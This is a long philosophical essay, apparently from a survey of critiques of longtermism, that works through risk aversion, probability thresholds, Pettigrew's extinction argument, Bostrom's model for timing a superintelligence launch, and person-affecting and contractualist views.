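A ceiling can also favor a plan that is worse for everyone affected. Suppose 20 billion people are in danger, and one plan has a 50% chance of saving them all while another is certain to save 8 billion, chosen at random. The first plan gives everyone a better chance of surviving (50% against 40%), but the second has higher expected utility (0.44 against 0.33). Many people would accept this result because the first plan might leave no survivors, but they would then be giving weight to something besides each person's prospects.

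### Rounding tiny chances down to zero

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton proposes the simpler rule of treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. If the threshold is one in a billion, the long shot is worth nothing and the donor saves the 1,000, but if it is one in a trillion, the long shot is still worth a million lives. Wherever the threshold is set, crossing it makes an enormous difference. With a threshold of one in a billion, a 1.01 in a billion chance of securing 10^16 lives is worth about 10 million lives, while a 0.99 in a billion chance is worth none.

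Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists further drawbacks. Below the threshold, people stop caring how likely a disaster is or how bad it would be. They would be indifferent between a 9 in 10 billion and a 1 in 10 billion risk of extinction, and between either of these and the same risk of a single death.

Their choices also depend on how they describe the world. A one in a million chance of an engineered pandemic is well above the threshold. But if someone divides it into 10,000 possibilities according to where and when the outbreak starts, each with a 1 in 10 billion chance, every one falls below the threshold. The whole danger then drops out of the calculation, although nothing about it has changed.

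A more careful version, called tail discounting, avoids this. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes, up to a total probability of one in a billion at each end. The 10,000 pandemics are then next to each other in the ranking, and their probabilities add up. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure of this kind leads to either fanatical choices or circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with the situation doesn't help.

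Tail discounting can lead to fanatical choices. Suppose option A saves 1,000 people for certain and also has a one in a billion chance of securing 10^24 lives. Option B has no guaranteed benefit, but its chance of securing the 10^24 lives is higher by 10^-20. Tail discounting removes the first one in a billion from both. That leaves 1,000 lives for A and 10^-20 × 10^24 = 10,000 expected lives for B, so the donor gives up 1,000 certain lives for an extra chance of 10^-20.

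Ignoring chances below one in a billion also fails when a risk is split between decisions. Someone who follows this rule will say yes to 1,000 decisions in a row if each saves one life and adds 1 in 10 billion to the risk of losing 10^16 lives. Together the decisions save 1,000 people but create a 1 in 10 million risk, which is 100 times the threshold and an expected loss of a billion lives.

The obvious remedy is to judge the decisions as a group, but then the donor's original choice depends on the group's size. If eleven donors each have an independent long shot like this one, the chance that at least one succeeds is above one in a billion. Each donor should then ignore the long shot when choosing alone but take it when choosing as one of the eleven.

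### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Lara Buchak, a philosopher, developed a theory called risk-weighted expected utility, which lets people care more about the worse outcomes of a gamble than about the better ones. A function R turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. For a gamble with possible values u1, u2 and u3, from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility is

u1 + R(chance of at least u2) × (u2 − u1) + R(chance of u3) × (u3 − u2).

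The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by R(x), where x is the probability of getting that improvement. If R(x) = x, this is ordinary expected utility. If R(x) is x raised to a power above 1, each improvement gets less weight than its probability, and the person is risk-averse.

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) illustrates this with Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. One nature reserve will certainly show her 49 new species. Another offers a 50% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of none. Choosing the first seems sensible, although the second has a higher expected value. With the risk function R(x) = x^1.5, the gamble is worth 0.5^1.5 × 100, or about 35 species.

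For the donor, the same function makes the long shot worth

(10^-10)^1.5 × 10^16 = 10 lives,

so the sure thing is better by a factor of 100. Any power above 1.3 gives the same choice. But risk-weighting doesn't rule out fanaticism, because R of a positive probability is still positive. If the prize were 10^24 lives instead of 10^16, the long shot would be worth a billion lives even to this risk-averse donor.

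The choice can also change if the outcomes are whole futures and not just the lives the donor saves. Suppose humanity already has a 90% chance of a future with 10^16 lives, and the long shot raises that chance by 1 in 10 billion. The worst outcome is then extinction, and the long shot is a kind of insurance against it. Its risk-weighted value is about 1.4 million lives, compared with one million for someone who is neutral about risk. Risk aversion should therefore make people keener on preventing extinction if they think about the state of the world, but much less keen if they think about their own contribution.

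Because the theory gives up the axiom of independence, a risk-averse person can end up with less. In an earlier paper, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) gives Sheila a second trip. She can again see 49 new species for certain or gamble on seeing 100, but this time the gamble pays off exactly when the first one fails. If she plays safe on both trips, she sees 98 species, but taking both gambles would guarantee 100. Pettigrew answers that if she knows about both trips in advance, she will plan them together and see 100.

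This is a reasonable answer, but it makes risk aversion matter less. If someone plans a lifetime of donations together, most ordinary, independent risks even out, and their choices come close to maximising expected value. Buchak argues in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* that risk aversion can still be a good reason to divide the money among several charities. If two charities each have an independent 50% chance of achieving anything, splitting a donation between them raises the chance of doing some good to 75%.

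### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Preventing extinction looks like insurance only if extinction is the worst possible outcome, and Pettigrew's model includes a worse one. The model's unit of value is one year of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness, and its long future consists of 10 billion people living on Earth for a billion years.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
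| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

In the miserable future, most people suffer constantly, perhaps as slaves of a small ruling group. Pettigrew assumes this future is 100 times less likely than the happy one, because longtermists usually expect human welfare to keep rising.

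A donor can give to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity and raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion. The next table shows what the Happy Future Fund achieves, in millions of units.

| Effect of the donation | Expected value | Risk-weighted, with R(x) = x^1.5 |
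|---|---|---|
| Long happy future more likely | +1,010 | +4.8 |
| Mediocre or shorter future more likely | +1 | +1.5 |
| Long miserable future more likely | −10 | −15.2 |
| **Total** | **+1,001** | **−8.9** |

Someone who maximises expected value should give to the Happy Future Fund. A risk-averse donor gives the unlikely happy future about 1/200 of the weight it has in expected value, and the miserable one 1.5 times the weight. The Happy Future Fund is then worse than doing nothing, while the Quiet End Foundation is better than doing nothing by 8.9 million units. In this model, the same ranking holds for any power above about 1.4. At that power, Sheila would accept 38 species for certain instead of her gamble, so a donor doesn't need to be unusually risk-averse to reach this ranking.

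So far the argument applies only to risk-averse donors. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with the example of eight hikers roped together on a mountain. The leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to continue up a dangerous stretch where one slip would badly injure them all. Five would go on and three would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and concludes that anyone making a choice that could harm people should blend those people's attitudes to risk, giving extra weight to the cautious. Most people today are risk-averse, and people in the future probably will be too. So even a donor who enjoys risk should choose cautiously for them, which may mean supporting the Quiet End Foundation.

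In this example, risk aversion does not return priority to people alive today. If the same donation could save 100 children, it would add about 7,000 years of life. That is tiny compared with both the 1,001 million units that favour the Happy Future Fund under expected value and the 8.9 million that favour the Quiet End Foundation under risk aversion. The future still dominates the calculation, but the result now favours ending that future. In a 2019 lecture, Buchak used the same theory to argue for preventing extinction over improving present health, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether a terrible long future is among the possibilities.

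Pettigrew doesn't recommend hastening extinction. In the abstract of the published version, Pettigrew presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism.

### Replies to Pettigrew

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reply in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that if the danger is a miserable future, people should work to prevent it, for example by opposing permanent totalitarianism. Pettigrew's own numbers support this reply. The Quiet End Foundation lowers the probability of the miserable future by about one in a trillion, but it also lowers the probability of the good futures. A project that achieved the same reduction without that loss would gain 15 million units instead of 8.9 million.

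They also doubt that a quiet end is possible, because too many people want children for humanity to die out voluntarily. Anyone trying to hasten extinction would therefore probably turn to war, engineered diseases or dangerous AI, which could leave survivors in a much worse world. In the model, the Quiet End Foundation loses its whole advantage if its work adds even six in ten trillion to the chance of the miserable future.

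These replies are convincing as practical advice, but they don't show that survival is a good gamble for a risk-averse person. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that an earlier extinction might be better than a later one if those were the only options. The replies also don't restore the case for the Happy Future Fund, because a risk-averse donor who accepts them should give money to prevent terrible futures rather than extinction.

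The step from the hikers to future generations is weaker. The leader may have to turn back simply because she shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent, whatever their attitudes to risk. Decisions about the distant future also affect who will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who can either have a child now, with equal chances of a very happy and a very unhappy life, or wait and have a different child, who will certainly have a satisfactory life. The first child would grow up cautious and the second would love risk, so whichever child is born, the parent made the wrong choice by that child's standards.

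Mogensen, in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, also objects to using other people's attitudes in this way. One of his objections, as Pettigrew reports it in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), is that the principle appeals to what people could reasonably reject but can then overrule all of them. Suppose Asa and Bea can have 2 units of welfare each, or a gamble that gives 5 to one of them and nothing to the other. Both are cautious and want the 2 units. But the gamble always produces a total of 5 and the safe option only 4, so a utilitarian picks the gamble whatever attitude to risk they use. Pettigrew answers that people are owed a justification of the attitude to risk, and that the choice itself can still go against them. This is consistent, but it loses much of what made the hikers' case persuasive, since the leader turned back out of respect for what the cautious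 hikers wanted.

The conclusion also depends on the values in the model. If art, science and other achievements made the long happy future about three times as good as the miserable one is bad, a donor using a power of 1.5 would prefer the Happy Future Fund again. With a power of 1.6, the ratio would have to be about nine. Nobody knows the actual ratio or the right power nearly this precisely.

Another example from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh counts against the theory of choice itself. Two planets will either both become utopias (70%) or both become dystopias (30%), and the risk-averse people on one of them consider that gamble unacceptable. They can end their own civilisation now, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting them prevent civilisation on the other planet too. If R(x) = x^2, a utopia is worth 100 and a dystopia is worth −100, acting now scores −2 and waiting scores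 −15.5. Under the theory, they should therefore act now, even though waiting might let them stop the same unacceptable gamble on the other planet.

### The CURVE comparison

The research organisation Rethink Priorities compared real causes under several attitudes to risk in its series "Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation" (CURVE). In *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Duffy (2023) distinguishes three things a donor might want to avoid: making no difference or doing harm, relying on uncertain probabilities, and the worst states of the world.

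The table shows some of the results for moderate risk aversion, except in the third column of scores, which uses the stronger of two levels. Scores are powers of ten, so a score of 3 means that spending $1,000 does 1,000 units of good, and −3 means that it does 1,000 units of harm. The units differ between columns, so scores are best compared within a column.

| Project | Expected value | Avoiding no difference or harm | Avoiding uncertain probabilities | Avoiding the worst outcomes |
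|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, risky, effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years | 5.0 | −5.3 | −5.1 | 4.3 |
| Existential risk, safer, same duration | 4.6 | −3.8 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Existential risk, risky, 100 to 1,000 years | 3.2 | −3.3 | −3.1 | 2.3 |
| Existential risk, safer, 100 to 1,000 years | 2.8 | −1.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Campaigns against cages for hens | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

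The malaria charity's 1.3 in the first column stands for about 19 years of healthy life per $1,000. Work on existential risk with long-lasting effects does best both under expected value and for someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes. For someone who mainly wants to make a difference, all four existential-risk projects are worse than doing nothing, because they will probably achieve nothing and might backfire. For someone averse to uncertain probabilities, how much value a project keeps depends on how likely it is to backfire, and the safer ones keep most of theirs.

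Mild caution is enough to produce the negative scores. A donor who maximises expected value will give up saving 10 people for certain if there is more than a 1% chance of saving 1,000. According to Rethink Priorities, a donor who cares about making a difference and wants at least a 3% chance before making that trade should support none of the existential-risk projects. If R is a power function, a power of about 1.3 represents this donor's caution, which is less than that of Pettigrew's donor.

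Many of the inputs are guesses, including how long the benefits last. The hen campaigns do well partly because Duffy assumes that hens can feel a good deal. If hens can feel much less, the campaigns would be less than ten times as cost-effective as the malaria charity. The last column also leaves out Pettigrew's problem, because its bad outcomes are the suffering of hens, the suffering of shrimp and the loss of the future, but not a long miserable future. Adding that outcome could make the high scores for existential risk negative.

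Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that, under general conditions, people who are averse to uncertain probabilities will give up, for no gain, something they could have kept for free. After the series, Rethink Priorities decided to keep calculating expected value but also to apply risk-averse rules, and to look for projects that do well under all of them. That is sensible for a funder who can't decide between the theories, but it favours projects with modest, reliable benefits, and the original question was whether to favour those projects.

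### Requiring only stochastic dominance

Tarsney proposes a much less demanding rule, under which an option is irrational only if another stochastically dominates it, meaning that the other has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Neither of the donor's options dominates the other when the two are considered alone. The sure thing has the better chance of saving at least 1,000 people, and the long shot has the better chance of saving at least 1,001, so the donor may choose either.

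On its own, this rule is far too permissive, because it would let someone choose a 1% chance of saving 1,001 people over saving 1,000 for certain. *Infinite Ethics 101* (2022) calls it absurd to leave options unranked whenever neither dominates the other, and proposes dominance as a backup when expected values fail.

Tarsney answers that people never choose in isolation. Suppose, as in Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument, that the donor cares about the total value in the universe, here the number of good lives, and is very unsure what it is. For any target total, the sure thing helps to reach it only if the rest of the universe falls short by 1,000 lives or fewer. The long shot can make up any shortfall of up to 10^16 lives, but it works only once in 10 billion times. If shortfalls of every size in that range are about equally likely, the long shot can fill 10^13 times as many of them. Even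 with its low chance of working, it is then 1,000 times as likely to make the difference, the same ratio as in the expected values. If it has this advantage for every target, it dominates the sure thing, and the donor has to take it.

The amount of uncertainty this requires depends on the long shot's chance of success. Assume the donor's uncertainty about the rest of the universe follows a two-sided exponential distribution, which has a peak in the middle and fatter tails than a bell curve. The long shot then dominates once the average error in the donor's estimate exceeds roughly 1,000 lives divided by the chance of success. All the long shots in this table have an expected value of a million lives.

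| Chance of success | Lives secured | Average error needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^9 | 1 million lives |
| 1 in 10 billion | 10^16 | 10 trillion lives |
| 10^-30 | 10^36 | 10^33 lives |
| 10^-100 | 10^106 | 10^103 lives |

Ordinary gambles therefore become required at modest levels of uncertainty, while extreme ones like Pascal's mugging stay optional. This is attractive because the line between them depends on the donor's own uncertainty rather than an arbitrary threshold. The drawback is that what a donor must do on Earth depends on how unsure they are about distant galaxies. A donor who cares only about the difference they make has no such uncertainty, so nearly everything stays optional for them.

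Tarsney, as quoted by a commenter on Duffy's report, thinks people choosing between existential risk and safer causes are probably uncertain enough that they must put existential risk first when it has the higher expected value. But he calls such cases "borderline" because other reasonable estimates could reverse that conclusion.

The commenter doubts that there is enough uncertainty of the kind Tarsney's result requires. The value of the rest of the universe must be independent of what the donor's options would achieve, but many uncertainties affect both. For example, someone who doesn't know whether digital minds are conscious is therefore unsure both how much value distant civilisations contain and how much the long shot would secure.

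## Which moral views do critics put in place of the sum of welfare?

Caps, thresholds and risk weights change how a donor acts on a total of welfare, but most of them don't change the total. Bostrom's 10^52 future lives and Greaves and MacAskill's 10^24 dominate that total only if creating a happy person is as great a benefit as saving one. Many critics deny this, and some deny that morality is about adding up benefits.

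### Is it good to add happy people?

Setiya's *The New Moral Mathematics*, a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, starts from fairly modest numbers. If humanity survives at a tenth of its current population for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, there will be 8 trillion more people. Suppose a utilitarian can either save a million lives today or lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. The second option saves 8 million lives in expectation, so the utilitarian should choose it and let the million people die.

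Setiya replies with the intuition of neutrality, which holds that adding a person to the world does not in itself make it better or worse. Jan Narveson expressed a similar idea in 1973 with the slogan that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. The best argument for it is that someone who dies young loses decades of life, while someone who is never conceived loses nothing, because there is no such person. A couple who decide against having a child haven't wronged anyone. *Neutrality about creating good lives* (Steele, 2022) quotes Setiya's conclusion that if neutrality is right, "the longtermist's mathematics rest on a mistake".

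Neutrality is one version of the person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist anyway. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) describes a position on which human extinction, other things equal, makes things neither better nor worse, and what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist. Other things are rarely equal, since a sudden extinction would kill eight billion people. But the view changes how much worse extinction is than a smaller disaster. Setiya reverses Parfit's judgement and thinks the difference between peace and the death of 99% of people is greater than the difference between that loss and extinction, which adds only 80 million deaths to 7.9 billion.

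Neutrality can't mean that adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before. Suppose two people have welfare levels of 2 and 3, and a third could be added at level 4 or level 5. If either addition left the world exactly as good as before, the two larger worlds would be equally good, but the one with the person at level 5 is clearly better. Defenders of neutrality therefore say that the larger worlds aren't comparable with the original. Steele uses an example from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz to show the consequences of this claim.

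| World | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 4 | doesn't exist |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 |

E is D with one person added, so by neutrality it isn't worse than D. F is better than E, because it is more equal and has a higher total. If D were better than F, D would also be better than E, which neutrality rules out. So F isn't worse than D, even though the second person has lost a unit and the only other change is that someone new exists. The philosopher John Broome calls neutrality "greedy" because adding a person can cancel out a loss in this way.

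Neutrality about adding people can also cancel out gains. Steele points out that world peace would be far better than extinction for everyone alive today. But peace would also lead to vast numbers of additional people, so neutrality may imply that it isn't better than extinction. This is a serious problem for critics who adopt neutrality to protect the interests of the living.

Chappell objects in *Puzzles for everyone* that Setiya never mentions the problems with the view that new happy lives add no value. On that view, a future utopia is no better than a lifeless rock, and a good enough party for the people alive now could make up for there being nobody after them. Chappell suggests that anyone comfortable with that trade imagine Cleopatra making the decision two thousand years ago. Chappell adds that extra happy years clearly make a life better, so it would be odd if extra happy lives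 counted for nothing.

The comparison with a single life is weak, because a person who dies early misses the extra years, while a person who never exists misses nothing. A commenter also points out that people can be glad to be alive without thinking it important to create others like them. The party example is harder to answer, because most people would think that a generation that gave up the whole human future for a very good party had done something terrible, even if everyone alive had agreed to it.

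### Superintelligence for people who are alive now

A simpler person-affecting view counts only the people who exist today. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this view to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities, and leaves the interests of possible future people for later work. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

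In the simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful launch leads to medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching now raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

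A rise in the average is a poor test by itself. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would also raise the average from 40 years to 42. Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, answers critics of the 97% figure by pointing out that it comes only from the simplest model and isn't the paper's conclusion.

The later models ask how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before a launch, m1 the rate after a successful one, and r the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

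(m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + r).

After that, ordinary deaths take more years of life than further safety work saves. The table lists some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
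| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay before launch is 9.4 years. Discounting later years by 3% a year raises it to 11.3. Also assuming that life after the launch would be twice as good lowers it to 6.7, and letting each extra year of life matter less than the one before brings it back up to 8.4. Giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since the old and the sick can't wait as long.

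Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have a finished system to test, so his rough advice is to reach that point quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could drive the work underground or require oppressive enforcement, and says that the models alone don't justify any policy.

The model overstates the harm of short delays because its death rate is too high. People have 40 years left on average, so it uses a rate of one death per 40 people each year, or 200 million deaths. But most people alive today will die decades from now, and the current 170,000 deaths a day add up to only 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. With 0.8% in the formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about 11 years instead of eight months. The correct delay would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate rises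 as today's population ages.

### How the advice reverses

Someone who cares about humanity's whole future loses much less by waiting. Individual deaths hardly affect the total, so the main danger in waiting is that some other disaster destroys humanity first. The same formula covers this case if m0 is the yearly risk of such a disaster and a successful launch removes that risk. Every row below starts from a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year.

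| Who counts | Yearly loss from waiting | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, with Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 8 months | 19% |
| People now alive, with today's death rate | 0.8% | 11 years | 6% |
| Everyone who might ever live | 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% |
| Everyone, if other dangers are smaller | 0.01% | 51 years | 0.09% |

The two sides disagree about when to launch even though both have multiplied correctly. A launch that is justified by the standards in the first row would be reckless by those in the last two, but a 75-year-old would probably die during a 29-year delay.

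Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also takes humanity's point of view, and was surprised to find that a risk of a few per cent could still be a rational gamble. People who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. Bostrom has known about this conflict between the two points of view since his 2003 paper. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, notes that the person-affecting perspective "favors speed".

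Concern for people alive today doesn't always favor haste in building superintelligence. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the position in favor of haste "abhorrent" under present circumstances, partly because he is 58 and fears that the race to build superintelligence will kill him before he is 65. The models also leave out some of what people want. Many would give up years of their own lives to make sure their children have a future, so a view that counts everything existing people care about would recommend longer delays than one that counts only their years of life.

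### Living people as a rounding error

Barnett doubts that this concern extends very far into the future. Birth rates are falling around the world, political debate is mostly about people now alive, and in a survey by Schubert and colleagues, people didn't find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it most directly. In his view, a government that blocks medical progress by pausing AI harms patients, just as someone would by holding a gun to a surgeon's head.

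Barnett objects to longtermism on moral grounds because, with more than 10^23 potential future people in the calculation, billions of living ones "effectively become a rounding error". If the total is 10^23, everyone alive today makes up about one part in 12 trillion of it. Raising the chance of that future by one in ten trillion would outweigh saving all eight billion of them. Barnett calls this a "ghastly moral stance" and would reject it even if he thought AI was more dangerous than he does.

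It fairly describes what the calculation recommends, but adding up lives gives a living person the same weight as a future one. A single patient is already a rounding error in a large country's health budget, and few people think this shows that health ministers shouldn't count lives. The objection needs the further claim that the living would suffer a real loss, while nobody suffers if the future people never exist. That is the intuition of neutrality again, with the problems that Steele and Chappell describe.

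Barnett admits that his case for speed also depends largely on the factual claim that the risk from AI is low. If AI is likely to kill everyone, people alive today have the strongest reason to slow it down.

### What could each person object to?

*What We Owe the Future* opens by asking readers to imagine living every human life in turn, from prehistory to the end of time. A review in The Philosopher points out that this presents a duty to others as a duty to oneself. It can make sense for a person to accept a hard year for the sake of thirty good ones, but if the good years go to other people, the person who suffers gets nothing in return.

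Under contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every principle that would allow it. People can object only on their own behalf, so a crowd can't add its small complaints together to outweigh one person's large complaint. This explains why it seems wrong to let someone suffer terribly so that millions can avoid a speck of dust in the eye.

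Tiny risks are harder for contractualism to handle. Suppose a government can rescue one trapped miner, or spend the same money to lower everybody's risk of death by one in a million. Across eight billion people, the second option saves 8,000 lives in expectation. But the miner will certainly die without help, and nobody else can complain of more than an extra one in a million chance of dying. A contractualist who compares people's prospects in advance will therefore rescue the miner, which seems wrong when thousands of others will die as a result.

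Other contractualists compare the complaints people will have once everyone knows what happened. If the risks are independent, about 8,000 people will die, each with as strong a complaint as the miner's. But a one in a million risk of extinction will probably kill nobody. Since there is only a tiny chance that anyone will ever have such a complaint, even this version of contractualism may give the risk little weight.

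Bed nets don't save identifiable people either, but they do much better by this standard. If a net costs $5 and saving one life costs $4,000, each net has about a 1 in 800 chance of saving someone. The $10 million sewage network lowers each person's risk of dying in an extinction by 2 × 10^-11, which is about 60 million times smaller. A huge future population doesn't change this comparison, because people who never exist can't object.

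Contractualists can still have reason to reduce existential risk, because they can judge a whole policy instead of one donation. Suppose a tax of $100 per person would cut everybody's chance of dying in a global catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. Each person would gain a 1 in 200 chance of being saved by the policy, and anyone who could afford the $100 would struggle to object. So the theory can support a large public programme against a substantial risk while giving very little support to a project that is very unlikely to succeed.

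### Crary's attack on the detached standpoint

The philosopher Alice Crary thinks even Setiya concedes too much by arguing about whether extra people make the world better. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), she traces the problem to the idea that a person can measure well-being from what utilitarians call the "point of view of the universe", without belonging to any particular place or history. This idea seems to make it possible to compare a child in Malawi with a hen on a farm or a digital mind a million years from now.

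Crary thinks that anyone who tries to see the world this way will miss injustice. A death from a heatwave looks the same in a table whatever caused it. To understand why such deaths fall so heavily on Indigenous peoples and other historically oppressed groups, you have to know how existing institutions came about and whom they serve. Crary accuses MacAskill and Ord of asking whether climate change will cause extinction or "only" kill billions, and of considering only remedies that leave the economic system as it is. Some effective altruists reply that they can use their method to evaluate social movements too. Crary answers that they will misjudge those movements, because their abstract method leaves out the history that explains what the movements are fighting.

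On this account, philosophers created the puzzles of population ethics themselves, and the right response is "to dissolve not solve them". Virtue ethics, which is concerned with what a just or compassionate person would do, raises similar doubts. A compassionate person responds to particular people in trouble, and someone who cared as much about strangers a million years from now as about friends and neighbours might lead a less meaningful life.

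Crary is right that an estimate of lives saved can leave out who caused a harm and who owes whom a remedy. But she goes too far in calling the question about extra people empty. That question comes up whenever someone asks how much a society should sacrifice so that humanity can continue after everyone now alive has died. Her complaint that longtermists neglect huge numbers of people who are already dying also relies on counting people. And a government can't work out how much to spend on detecting asteroids from the history of colonialism.

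### The train to crazy town

Effective altruists talk about a "train to crazy town", on which each stop is a stranger conclusion of utilitarian reasoning than the last. Hurka's button is one of the later stops. Most people who follow this reasoning want to stop somewhere, but McLaughlin, a sympathetic critic of the movement, doubts that there is a principled place to stop, because every conclusion follows from the same starting point. McLaughlin's argument builds on a 1996 paper by Tyler Cowen.

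One option, A, might be far better than another, B, in every way except possibly welfare. For example, A might respect people's rights while B violates them. If B's welfare keeps increasing and nothing else changes, either B eventually becomes the better option, so that enough welfare outweighs everything else, or A stays better however much welfare B contains. In the second case, extra welfare must matter less and less.

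Additional welfare must also lose importance quickly. Suppose A's other merits are worth 1,000 points and the first unit of welfare in B is worth one. If every further unit is worth half as much as the one before, B's welfare can never be worth 2 points. But if the second unit is worth a half, the third a third, the fourth a quarter and so on, B overtakes A after about 10^434 units. A theory that keeps welfare from ever outweighing everything else must therefore treat additional lives as almost worthless beyond some point. Effective altruists can't easily accept that, since their movement began with the claim that numbers matter.

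As with fanaticism, spreading one's confidence over several moral theories doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking of options. McLaughlin would rather drop the assumption that a moral theory must be able to compare any two options, known as universal domain. Then, as welfare in B increases, at some point neither option is better and people have to use judgement. This fits Cowen's view that utilitarian calculation works for some questions and not for others. There may be no single correct place to stop using it, but it can still be right to stop somewhere, just as a country has good reason to set a voting age even though nobody can prove that 18 is the right one.

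This position is more honest than claiming to have a complete theory and ignoring it whenever the results look bad. But like Cowen's view, it still leaves donors to decide whether 10^24 lives are too many to multiply. McLaughlin accepts that effective altruists have no good account of the limits of their own reasoning.

### Beneficence as one commitment among others

Chappell warns in *Puzzles for everyone* that gaps in a theory "shouldn't be mistaken for solutions". Every serious moral view includes some duty to help others and has to deal with uncertainty, so the puzzles aren't only for utilitarians. Even John Rawls, the best-known critic of utilitarianism in the twentieth century, thought a moral theory that ignored consequences would be irrational. *Puzzles for some*, a reply to Chappell, accepts that the puzzles of population ethics apply to everyone but questions whether those about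 tiny probabilities do.

Chappell wants people to accept a narrower view than utilitarianism, which he calls beneficentrism. It holds that promoting the general welfare is deeply important and should be one of the central projects of a person's life. Utilitarians think promoting welfare is the whole of morality, but other people can combine beneficentrism with respect for rights and special duties to their families. Someone who holds the combined view might give a tenth of their income to whatever does the most good, but wouldn't steal or neglect a sick child in order to give more.

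In the comments on the essay, Chappell applies the same idea to the choice between helping Ann, who exists, and creating Ben, who would be just as happy. We have a general reason to want a better world, which either choice would satisfy, but we also have reasons to want what is good for Ann in particular. Ann therefore has the stronger claim, though Ben's possible happiness still counts. This view avoids the conclusion that a utopia is no better than a lifeless rock, and it explains why saving a life seems more urgent than creating one.

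It doesn't settle what happens when there is one Ann and 10^23 possible Bens. If the general reason grows with every Ben, it will eventually outweigh everything we owe Ann, as in McLaughlin's dilemma. Chappell suggests that some partiality towards particular people, together with diminishing value for additional goods, might prevent this in at least some cases, but he is far from confident. Beneficentrism is a good reason to take existential risk seriously, but how much of a budget the risk should receive depends on limits that nobody has worked out.

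### What concern for living people can justify

A person can set all this aside and still think governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes. American government agencies commonly treat preventing one death as worth about $10 million. There are about 340 million Americans, so lowering the chance of a disaster that would kill them all by one in a thousand saves 340,000 lives in expectation. By the agencies' standard, that is worth up to $3.4 trillion. This argument doesn't depend on future generations, digital minds or a long future in space.

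A donor who could instead buy bed nets has to demand more for the money. In *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as deaths prevented*, Karnofsky asks whether preventing extinction is like saving the 8 billion people alive today, the 80 billion who will live over the next ten generations, or the 625 quadrillion who, on one estimate, could ever be born. The table converts these figures into spending limits at $4,000 per life and adds Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate.

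| Lives that extinction would cost | Most that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth | Smallest cut in risk worth $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | $320 billion | 1 in 32,000 |
| 80 billion | $3.2 trillion | 1 in 320,000 |
| 625 quadrillion | $25 quintillion | 1 in 2.5 trillion |
| 10^24 | $40 septillion | 1 in 4 quintillion |

The first limit is generous. If spending a billion dollars on better vaccines and protective equipment lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000, it would save 800,000 living people in expectation, more than three times as many as nets would. But as the best projects run out, the next billion will eventually buy less than a 1 in 32,000 reduction, and the donor should then go back to nets. The $25 quintillion in the third row is about 200,000 years of the world's present economic output, so a strong longtermist would run out of money, or of projects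 that anyone could tell apart from useless ones, long before reaching the limit.

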